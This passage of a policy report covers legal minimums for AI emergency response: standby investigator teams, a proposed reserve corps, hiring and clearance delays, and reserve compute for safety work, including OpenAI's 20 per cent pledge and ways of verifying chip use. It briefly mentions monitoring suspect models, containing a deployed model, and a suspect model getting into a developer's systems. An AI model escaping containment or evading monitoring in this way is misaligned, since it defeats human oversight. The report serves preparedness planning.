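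This happened while the public was growing anxious about reports of AI agents acting out of control, when a standby team would have had the most to do. A legal minimum wouldn't have filled the centre's director post, but it would have required someone to explain who would investigate if one of those reports became an emergency.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. But authorising money only allows Congress to provide it later, so the centre could have a permanent legal basis and still lack the budget for a standby team.

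Other agencies, including the national laboratories and the intelligence services, have some of the right people. Nobody has a full list of those with security clearances, and agencies often don't know what skills other agencies' staff have. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some have since left.

### Why the government can't hire them in time

The US government has three fairly quick ways to bring in outside experts without a normal competition for the job. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners found that even these routinely take three to six months.

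| Route | Who is eligible | Time to hire | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies, and the lender can recall its employee at any time |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone | Could be short, but internal reviews slow it down | The expert can't do work that regular employees do |
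| Appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone | Weeks or months, possibly days in a crisis | Lasts 30 days, with one extension of 30 more |

Assignments are delayed because lawyers on both sides have to agree on who pays the salary, and because the agency can't certify a new organisation as eligible until it has a particular person to borrow. Hiring an expert is delayed because the agency has to check that the job doesn't overlap with the work of its own staff. The rule against overlap is awkward for AI incidents, because the agencies most likely to need more evaluators are those that already employ a few.

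Investigators may also need security clearances. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Some agencies reject people for drug use that others would overlook, and an agency may take weeks or months to accept another agency's clearance. People who aren't American citizens can't get a clearance, and in 2022 they earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates from American universities. New staff then normally wait a few more weeks for building passes, computers and access to files.

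Contracts can be faster because in an urgent case an agency can skip full competition, and a losing bidder's protest doesn't suspend the contract, as it did with the ventilators. Agencies can also redirect contractors who already work for them, if their contracts allow it. But those contractors mostly modernise the government's computer systems, so few are likely to know how to investigate a misbehaving model.

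### The proposed reserve corps

The most ambitious of the six recommendations by O'Brien and colleagues is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and non-profits and clear them in advance. They would keep their normal jobs until an emergency, and those jobs would be protected in a similar way to military reservists' jobs. They would train together regularly, perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside big AI conferences that many of them would attend anyway.

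The paper gives three main reasons for preferring a reserve to a large permanent staff. First, employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much. Leading researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while the government's pay limits are in six figures. Second, the people who work on the newest models know them best. Third, a reserve's mix of skills can change as the threats change. The second reason is particularly good, because the reservists' employers would keep their skills current for free. But an employer may need its reservists on the same day the government does, as can happen with emergency nurses in an army reserve.

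Reservists would count as Special Government Employees, a status for people who work for the government on no more than 130 days a year. They could keep collecting their usual salaries while serving. A reservist working five days a week would reach the limit after six months, which is long enough for most emergencies.

The corps also needs a host, and none of the candidates is ideal. The White House has prestige, but a new president could easily drop the programme. The Department of Energy has the scientists but doesn't specialise in emergencies. Homeland Security specialises in emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. NIST understands the technology best because of its testing centre, but it has little experience of crises. After the centre's turbulent year, the case for a law that names the corps's host and sets its minimum size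 looks stronger than it did in 2025.

A cheaper version uses "zero-hour" contracts. Experts get their clearances and passes in advance, then bill the government only for the hours they work. FEMA, the US disaster agency, already arranges contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. But an expert who earns nothing for being available has little reason to turn down other work, so even a long list of experts could yield few who are free when needed. If the government paid them to be available, it could insist that they come. The EU pays for some commitment in advance through its Cybersecurity Reserve, though it hasn't set a minimum there either.

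### A larger permanent centre

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a bigger permanent institution. The testing centre would become "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If the lower budget goes with the lower number of staff and the higher with the higher, each technical post would cost between about $840,000 and just over $1 million a year, including support staff and equipment.

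Emergency assessment would be one of the centre's three core functions. The director could add warnings about AI to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. These powers would help get a worrying result to somebody who can act on it, which adding evaluators would not do.

The emergency staff are the least secure part of the plan. The memo suggests building up evaluation first and adding full emergency capacity after at least 18 months. If Congress cut the funding before then, the centre would have researchers but perhaps no emergency team. The staffing plan divides people among research, security testing, policy and support, with no separate share for emergencies. Presumably the researchers and testers would leave their usual work to respond, so a legal minimum should state how many of them must be free to do so.

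Staff at a permanent centre can start work on an emergency the same day and already know whom to call. A reserve corps can add more people and unusual skills a few days later. The government could therefore have a small permanent team and a larger reserve. Many fire services combine full-time and part-time crews in this way.

### Which skills to include

The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues offers a method for choosing the skills. They define a capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in public use. To avoid preparing only for familiar threats, they built scenarios for each kind of crisis from every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. American emergency planners had made this mistake in an earlier list of 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.

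For each capability and scenario, the researchers asked whether the capability applied, whether a government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then scored how well it would work and how much it might harm others. Getting government institutions to act together and working with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking method, but they were rarely decisive. Getting institutions to act was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a model in public use.

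Only 13 of 65 capabilities were rated, so the results can't justify specific numbers in a law, but the contrast is plausible. A standby team of only evaluators would lack people who can bring agencies together and people who know how to take a model out of service. The second group is probably small and mostly employed by developers and cloud computing companies, so a government would have to recruit them deliberately.

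### Who counts and how fast they must start

To count towards the minimum, an evaluator might need a valid security clearance and no other emergency duty, as well as recent experience of testing models. The law should set a separate minimum for each job, as with reservists' skills. Some parts of an investigation won't involve secret information, so the team could reserve some places for foreign experts without clearances.

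Existing incident-reporting deadlines help to set the readiness time. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list several. California requires developers to report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

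If a developer takes two days to report an incident and the team then takes three to assemble, the investigation starts on the fifth day. It makes sense to have a few permanent staff start within two hours of a report, the other permanent staff within a day, and reservists within three days. The first group could judge how serious the incident is, so that the government doesn't call up dozens of people for a false alarm.

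Standby staff can do little without access to the model and its records. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests building on the centre's voluntary agreements with developers to arrange emergency access, but these may not be enough if a developer fears a lawsuit or a ban. A law that sets a minimum for staff must therefore also require developers to preserve their logs and give the team access to them, within a shorter deadline than the team has to get ready.

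Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices, would already have much of this access. They could start within minutes and would know where the developer keeps its records. But they depend on the developer's cooperation and may have become friendly with the people they would investigate. The government could count them towards the minimum if it could direct their work in an emergency and the developer couldn't send them home. Investigators from elsewhere should then draw the conclusions from the evaluators' findings.

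### Reservists who work for the developer

Suppose a third of the reservists work for one large developer, and that developer's model causes the emergency. They know the model best, but they can't credibly investigate their own employer, and many of them own its shares. Their employer will also want them for its own response. The emergency would therefore make a third of the reserve unavailable.

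Special Government Employees face looser rules on conflicts of interest than other officials, but a criminal law still bars them from working on a matter that directly affects their own finances or their employer's. Employees of a rival company might also have a conflict, since a ban on a competitor's model could increase their company's sales. Selling their shares in the company would remove part of the problem, but few people would do that for a few weeks of government work. Agencies can issue waivers, but they normally consider them case by case, which takes time.

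The government can do some of this work before any emergency. Each reservist could declare their employer and investments every year, and lawyers could decide in advance which developers' incidents that person may work on. The developer's own staff could still explain how the model works, but as witnesses rather than team members. The law could also limit the share of reservists from any one employer, and count toward the minimum only those left after removing the largest employer's group. This follows the same principle as the grid operators' rule about the largest single failure.

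### A worked example

All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a serious incident at one developer needs 40 people, enough to cover days and nights.

| Job | People at work |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing what the model did | 12 |
| Testing it for other dangers | 12 |
| Helping affected organisations | 8 |
| Advising on restrictions | 4 |
| Coordinating the work | 4 |

Permanent staff fill 16 of these places because some of the work has to begin at once. Reservists fill the other 24. On any given day, a permanent employee has a 90 per cent chance of being available and a reservist has a 70 per cent chance, since some reservists will be ill or travelling and some employers will refuse to release them.

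If people's absences are independent, the government needs 20 permanent staff for a 95 per cent chance that at least 16 can come, and 41 reservists for the same chance that at least 24 can. The chance that both groups are large enough is about 92 per cent. If the permanent staff and reservists can fill in for each other, the chance of having 40 people in total is about 99 per cent, so it is worth some effort to train people for a second job.

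The 41 reservists must all be free to work on the incident. If the law lets one employer supply up to a fifth of the corps, the government needs 51 reservists, so that 41 are left when ten have a conflict of interest. If one employer could supply half, the government would need 82. If the incident involved two developers, each employing a fifth of the corps, it would need 67. Limiting each employer's share is much cheaper than recruiting and clearing another 31 people, though it means turning away some of the best candidates.

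A permanent employee might cost $500,000 a year. A reservist might cost $50,000, half as an availability payment and half for exercises, equipment and clearances. The legal minimum of 20 permanent staff and 51 reservists would then cost about $12.6 million a year, slightly more than the American centre's whole budget. A team with no reservists would need 48 permanent staff and cost $24 million. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of such an emergency, the mixed team is worth its cost if it prevents an average of at least $126 million of losses per emergency.

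The weakest assumption is that reservists' absences are independent. A flaw shared by several developers' models could keep many reservists at their own companies. If only 40 per cent of the 51 could come, the government would get about 20, even if none of them had a conflict of interest. A designer concerned about this should pay for more permanent staff or recruit more heavily from universities and non-profits, whose researchers are less likely to own a developer's shares. However, universities may also refuse to release many people at once.

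An overseer can test some of these assumptions with an unannounced exercise. The overseer could give the team an unfamiliar model and the records of a staged incident, then measure how many people arrive and how long they take to find the cause. After two or three exercises, the government could replace the 70 and 90 per cent with its own figures.

### Keeping the tests up to date

Evaluators need test suites, which are sets of questions and tasks that test what a model can do. A suite that sits unused becomes outdated. Newer models may do well on every task, so the results no longer show which one is more dangerous, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, so the model has in effect been trained on the answers. The software that runs the tests can stop working when developers change how their models connect to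 other programs. People also lose skills they don't use, but an outdated suite is harder to notice because it still produces a score.

Suppose an evaluation suite starts with 200 useful tasks and loses 15 per cent of those remaining every quarter. After a year without maintenance, about 104 would still be useful. To keep 200 useful tasks, the team has to write 30 new ones each quarter. If each takes five working days to write and check, that is 150 working days a quarter, or between two and three full-time staff.

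The 20 permanent staff in the example could do this between emergencies. They should also run the whole suite on every important new model, to learn how dangerous the model is and whether the suite still works. Some tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

A legal minimum could include rules for when test suites expire. For example, a suite might stop counting towards the minimum if nobody had run it on a leading model in the past three months, or if the best models passed more than 90 per cent of its tasks. Evaluators would still have to report the high scores, since a model that passes every test of dangerous knowledge may be dangerous, but they would also have to write harder tasks before the suite counted again.

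## A minimum of reserve computing power for safety work

Evaluators who reach an AI company within hours still need chips to run its model on. Suppose they have a suite of 200 tasks, try each one 50 times, and each attempt uses eight chips for an hour. They need 80,000 chip-hours, which takes more than three days on 1,000 chips or eight hours on 10,000. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs $160,000 either way.

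Urgent evaluation therefore needs many chips for a short time. In a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours, and this evaluation would use less than a thousandth of them. A permanent reserve of that size would be hard to justify for testing alone.

Monitoring and safety research can use much more computing power. Developers use programs, often AI models, to monitor other models, and in an emergency they might want to check every action of a suspect model instead of a sample. AI systems also do a growing share of safety research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five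 to seven days.

The experiment covered one problem with a clear score, and the company ran it on its own models. But if such results hold more widely, compute could partly make up for the shortage of human specialists. A thousand AI systems working as researchers, each using ten chips for 30 days, would need 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $14.4 million to rent.

### Three forms of reserve and what they cost

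A government or developer could leave chips idle until an emergency. It could reserve a fixed share of a developer's compute for ongoing safety work. Or it could buy callable compute, a right to take over chips that someone else is using commercially.

Keeping 10,000 chips idle at $2 an hour per chip costs 10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2, or about $175 million a year. If ordinary customers instead rented the chips at a 15 per cent discount and agreed to give them up at short notice, the government would pay for the discount, which is 30 cents an hour per chip, or about $26 million a year.

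| | Idle chips | Fixed safety share | Callable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of 10,000 chips | $175 million | Up to $175 million, minus the value of the research | $26 million, plus rent when used |
| Use in ordinary times | None | Safety research and monitoring | Any commercial work |
| Likely readiness time | Minutes | Hours, if researchers can stop | Minutes to hours |
| Main weakness | Cost | Hard to define safety work | Customers may resist giving chips up |

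The $2 rent is an assumption, and actual rents vary with the chip and the contract. Purchase prices give a rough check. Fist and colleagues put the cost of a rack-sized AI system at more than $3 million. If the rack holds 72 chips, as a common Nvidia design does, each chip costs about $42,000, or $1.19 an hour over four years. Rent must also cover electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, so $2 looks plausible and possibly low for the newest chips. At $3 an hour, the idle reserve would cost $263 million a year and the callable reserve $39 million.

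The 15 per cent discount is also a guess, but we can check whether customers would accept it. It saves them $2,628 a year per chip. If an emergency has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and takes the chip for 30 days, they lose it for an average of 36 hours a year. The discount is worth taking unless losing the chip costs them more than $73 an hour beyond the rent they stop paying. Cloud companies already sell computing time that they can take back within minutes, often at less than half the normal price, but they interrupt those customers far more often.

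If the government pays normal rent while it uses the chips, a 30-day emergency costs another $14.4 million. Callable compute stays cheaper than idle chips unless the government uses it for more than about 310 days a year. With the same 5 per cent chance of an emergency, callable compute is worth its cost if it prevents at least about $540 million of losses in each emergency, compared with $3.5 billion for idle chips.

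The location of callable compute also matters. Testers need a copy of the model, and a developer worried about leaks won't want to send one to an unfamiliar data centre. Most of the reserve should therefore be at the developer or its usual cloud provider, but some should be elsewhere in case the suspect model has got into the developer's own systems.

The government should also choose which jobs to interrupt. A training run can save its progress and resume a month later, so stopping it mostly just delays it, but a hospital that relies on a model to sort scans can't wait a month.

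### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The most prominent pledge to reserve compute for safety came from OpenAI in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

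The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got anything close to the promised amount. The team received a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets.

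Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike publicly complained that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. With Sutskever sidelined, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

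In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years and that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman repeated this in a post reproduced by NDTV (2024), promising at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

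The original announcement partly supports the reply, because it said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, and it described this work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the 20 per cent can include that existing work, the promise requires much less of OpenAI.

The amount was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year) by July 2023. The promise then covered 20,000 chip-years, or 5,000 chips for four years. If the company grew to 500,000 chips, those 5,000 would be only 1 per cent of its compute. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, the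 company could also wait until the summer of 2027 to provide nearly all of the promised compute.

A legal minimum could have settled most of this by specifying a base, a schedule and an auditor. The IEA recalculates its oil minimum every year, whereas OpenAI fixed its base as of a single date, in an industry that was growing very fast.

### The AI Futures Project's required shares

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tentatively proposed much larger minimums. It published *How to pace the US frontier* in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to control the pace of AI development. The paper suggests requiring each leading developer to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models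 more capable.

A developer with a million chips would have to use 250,000 of them for safety research. At $2 per chip per hour, that computing time would be worth about $4.4 billion a year. The developer could also meet the requirement by donating compute to non-profits that work on AI safety. It could keep earning money from the 70 per cent of its compute that goes to customers.

These figures are far above current practice. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The proposed 25 per cent is a share of all compute. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work took about 3 per cent of the total, and the company would have to increase it about eightfold to reach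 25 per cent.

The group would therefore start at about 5 per cent and raise the requirement once the rules were working. It recommends pilots of 5 to 20 per cent. It is confident about the full limits only from when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

The rules also have to stop companies from disguising research as work for customers. A developer could pay another firm to generate training data with the developer's model, then buy the data. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on data from customers. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check what the chips were used for, and the government would measure the models' abilities to see whether the shares needed changing.

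Even with these rules, the group assumes in its modelling that safety research speeds up capability research as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The effective limit on capability work is therefore about 10 per cent, double the official one.

This proposal sets a minimum for use, so it doesn't create idle capacity as this report defines it. But a law could easily add some by requiring that a fifth of the safety share be available for an emergency within four hours. The developer in the example would then have 50,000 chips on call, and the main drawback would be interrupted research. The people running those chips would also stay in practice, like the staff of a warm production line.

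### The Institute for Progress's conditional plan

The Institute for Progress would leave compute where it is until a company crosses a risk threshold. Fist and colleagues want the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and to set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to running existing models for customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against AI.

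In the terms used for other reserves, this is a release rule for callable compute. The capability researchers' chips are the reserve, and society pays almost nothing for it until the government calls on it. The report deliberately leaves the details open, including how many chips would move and how quickly. It recommends that the American testing centre write guidelines that include the thresholds and a plan for moving people and chips without bankrupting the companies. It doesn't claim that current risks justify a reallocation.

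A plan like this could work well if the threshold is clear and companies agree beforehand on what they will give up. Without that agreement, officials would have to negotiate over chips during the emergency, with companies that have a strong incentive to dispute that they crossed the threshold. A small legal minimum of reserve compute would give the government something to use while it negotiated for the rest.

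Fist and colleagues also want the centre to have at least $84 million a year and the power to sign contracts with developers. These contracts could include subsidised compute for the developers' safety teams. The right to call on 10,000 chips would cost nearly a third of that budget and more than twice the centre's present one.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post, combines a fixed share with a trigger. Companies would commit 25 per cent of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, scores 169. The trigger is clear, but the reason for 25 per cent is weak. The writer takes the midpoint of the 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety, which says little about what the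 last safety chip at an AI company is worth.

### Who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety work has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose regulator limits both how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays the end of a dangerous period and the better services that follow. The regulator should take compute only from customers if those services would be valuable enough, and otherwise take some from capability research too.

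In the model's baseline, taking compute from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. These results depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. They suggest that safety compute may do more good early on, which is a reason not to leave it idle. An emergency reserve is different because it is called on for weeks, and stopping capability research for a month takes nothing from customers at the time.

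*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to. There is no public account of what happened to the freed chips, so the pause doesn't show where compute goes when a developer slows down. OpenAI did say that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to compute use. If a job that needed 100 chips now needs 120, a sixth of them are used for monitoring. Some of the freed compute may have gone to monitoring, but it could equally have gone to customers or other research.

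A law that orders a pause should require the developer to report what it uses its chips for during the pause. Otherwise the developer could use them to generate data for its next training run, which the AI Futures Project considers one of the biggest pitfalls of a pause.

### Public clusters

A public cluster is a group of chips that a government owns or pays for and lets researchers use. Academics need them because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some safety research requires more compute than independent researchers can usually get. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an independent research fund set up by the British AI Security Institute. At $2 per chip per hour, that money would rent 10,000 chips for about 16 days.

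In 2023, the British government promised its AI Security Institute priority access to the national machines. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. Of these arrangements, priority access is the closest to callable compute, but it doesn't guarantee the institute a number of chips within a set time.

The American equivalent, a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, began in 2024 and relies on computing time from federal agencies and companies. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute and to report by January 2027. Researchers generally have to apply for time on such machines, and no known rule requires any of the three to keep part of its capacity free for an AI emergency.

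There is a good precedent for lending compute in a crisis. In March 2020 the American government, companies and universities formed a consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers free time on supercomputers. In 2021 a White House committee published a blueprint for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, but it doesn't appear to have become a standing programme. Voluntary contributions were enough in 2020 because everyone wanted the same thing. An AI company might be less willing to lend compute to researchers investigating its own model.

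### Ageing, diversion and stockpiling

Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same money. If the value of a $42,000 chip falls by 30 per cent a year, it is worth about $14,000 after three years, even if it has never been used. Callable compute largely avoids this problem because the supplier replaces its chips for commercial reasons, as a wholesaler rotates its stock of antibiotics. But if the contract specifies only a number of chips, the supplier has a reason to offer its oldest ones. The minimum should require enough compute to run a recent leading model at a stated speed, and the overseer should update the choice of model every year.

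A developer might also use the reserve to build a stronger model. Idle chips create the greatest temptation, because a company falling behind its competitors could easily find an excuse to borrow them. The best protection is to have an outside body control access to the idle chips and record every job run on them. The rule must still let someone use the reserve in an emergency, or the reserve would serve no purpose. Callable compute adds little temptation because the chips are already in use and the developer gains no new ones.

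Stockpiled compute could also speed up a later AI race. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because, if an international agreement collapsed, its members could suddenly use it all to build stronger AI. The project has proposed a deterrent for such agreements, called mutually assured compute destruction, which it considers less important for domestic rules.

This danger grows with the size of the restriction. Under the 70, 25 and 5 per cent rule, a developer with a million chips uses 50,000 for capability research. If the rule ended and the developer moved half of its chips to that research, the number used for it would immediately rise tenfold, to 500,000. Releasing an emergency reserve of 10,000 idle chips would add only 1 per cent to the developer's total. The danger therefore comes mostly from strict limits on research, and a legislature could reduce it by phasing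 those limits out over a year or two.

### Separating safety from capability research

The same research often makes a model both safer and more useful. In 2023 OpenAI described training models on human feedback as one of the techniques it was using to align AI with what people want. The technique also helped turn awkward text generators into popular products. A developer could honestly classify such research as either safety work or product work, and a regulator would know less about it than the company does.

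The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether companies publish the research instead of whether it is really about safety. By default, a company would have to publish the results and code of everything it runs on its safety compute. If it used that compute to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Starting the minimum at 5 per cent limits the damage even if all the compute goes into capability work.

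This is a clever rule, but it could discourage good research. A company won't test its newest model in a published experiment if its rivals could learn how the model works. The group accepts this and would let auditors approve exceptions for material such as code that reveals a model's design. The rule would need other exceptions too, because publishing the tasks in a secret test suite would ruin it, and publishing a model's answers about biological weapons could be dangerous. If companies do their most relevant safety work under exceptions, auditors will have to judge that work after all.

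The group's alternative is to have auditors confirm that the research is about safety and estimate how much it would also help the company's models. If it helped a lot, the government would adjust the minimum.

The overlap matters less for an emergency reserve, which can have a short list of permitted jobs. Testing a specific model for a specific danger, or reproducing a particular incident, is much easier to recognise than "safety research".

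### Checking how the chips are used

Verification is easiest for idle chips, because an electricity meter shows whether they are running. Fist and colleagues describe several more advanced methods, but none is mature. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

- Meters outside the chips can record power use. Training a model usually draws more power than running one, with large peaks as the chips work in step. A company might hide this by making one kind of work look like the other.
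- Secure hardware inside the chips can report limited facts about the code they run.
- Inspectors can automatically repeat a small sample of jobs to confirm that they match the company's description.
- A trusted AI system can read the company's confidential records, report only whether it followed the rules, and then have its memory erased. A company might find ways to trick it.

Power meters could help check a 70 per cent minimum for customers, but they can't check a 25 per cent minimum for safety, because training a model for a safety experiment looks much like training one for sale. Repeating jobs can show that the company ran the code it declared, but somebody still has to decide what the code was for.

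Inspectors can rerun randomly chosen jobs, much as they test randomly chosen ventilators, but a company could hide most of its forbidden work in one very large job that the draw might miss. Inspectors should therefore sample by chip-hour, so that a job using a tenth of the compute has a one-in-ten chance of selection in each draw.

Enforcing rules within one country may not require new technology. Fist and colleagues think ordinary legal enforcement could be enough. So does the AI Futures Project, which would rely mainly on auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers. Agreements between rival countries are harder to enforce, since neither side will want to depend on the other's courts.

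Callable compute needs a different check, because the main risk is that the supplier will not hand over the chips. Four times a year, an overseer could take over all 10,000 chips without warning for six hours and run a real evaluation on them. At normal rent this would cost $480,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of the yearly payment. If two governments called on the same day, the test would reveal whether the supplier had promised them the same chips.
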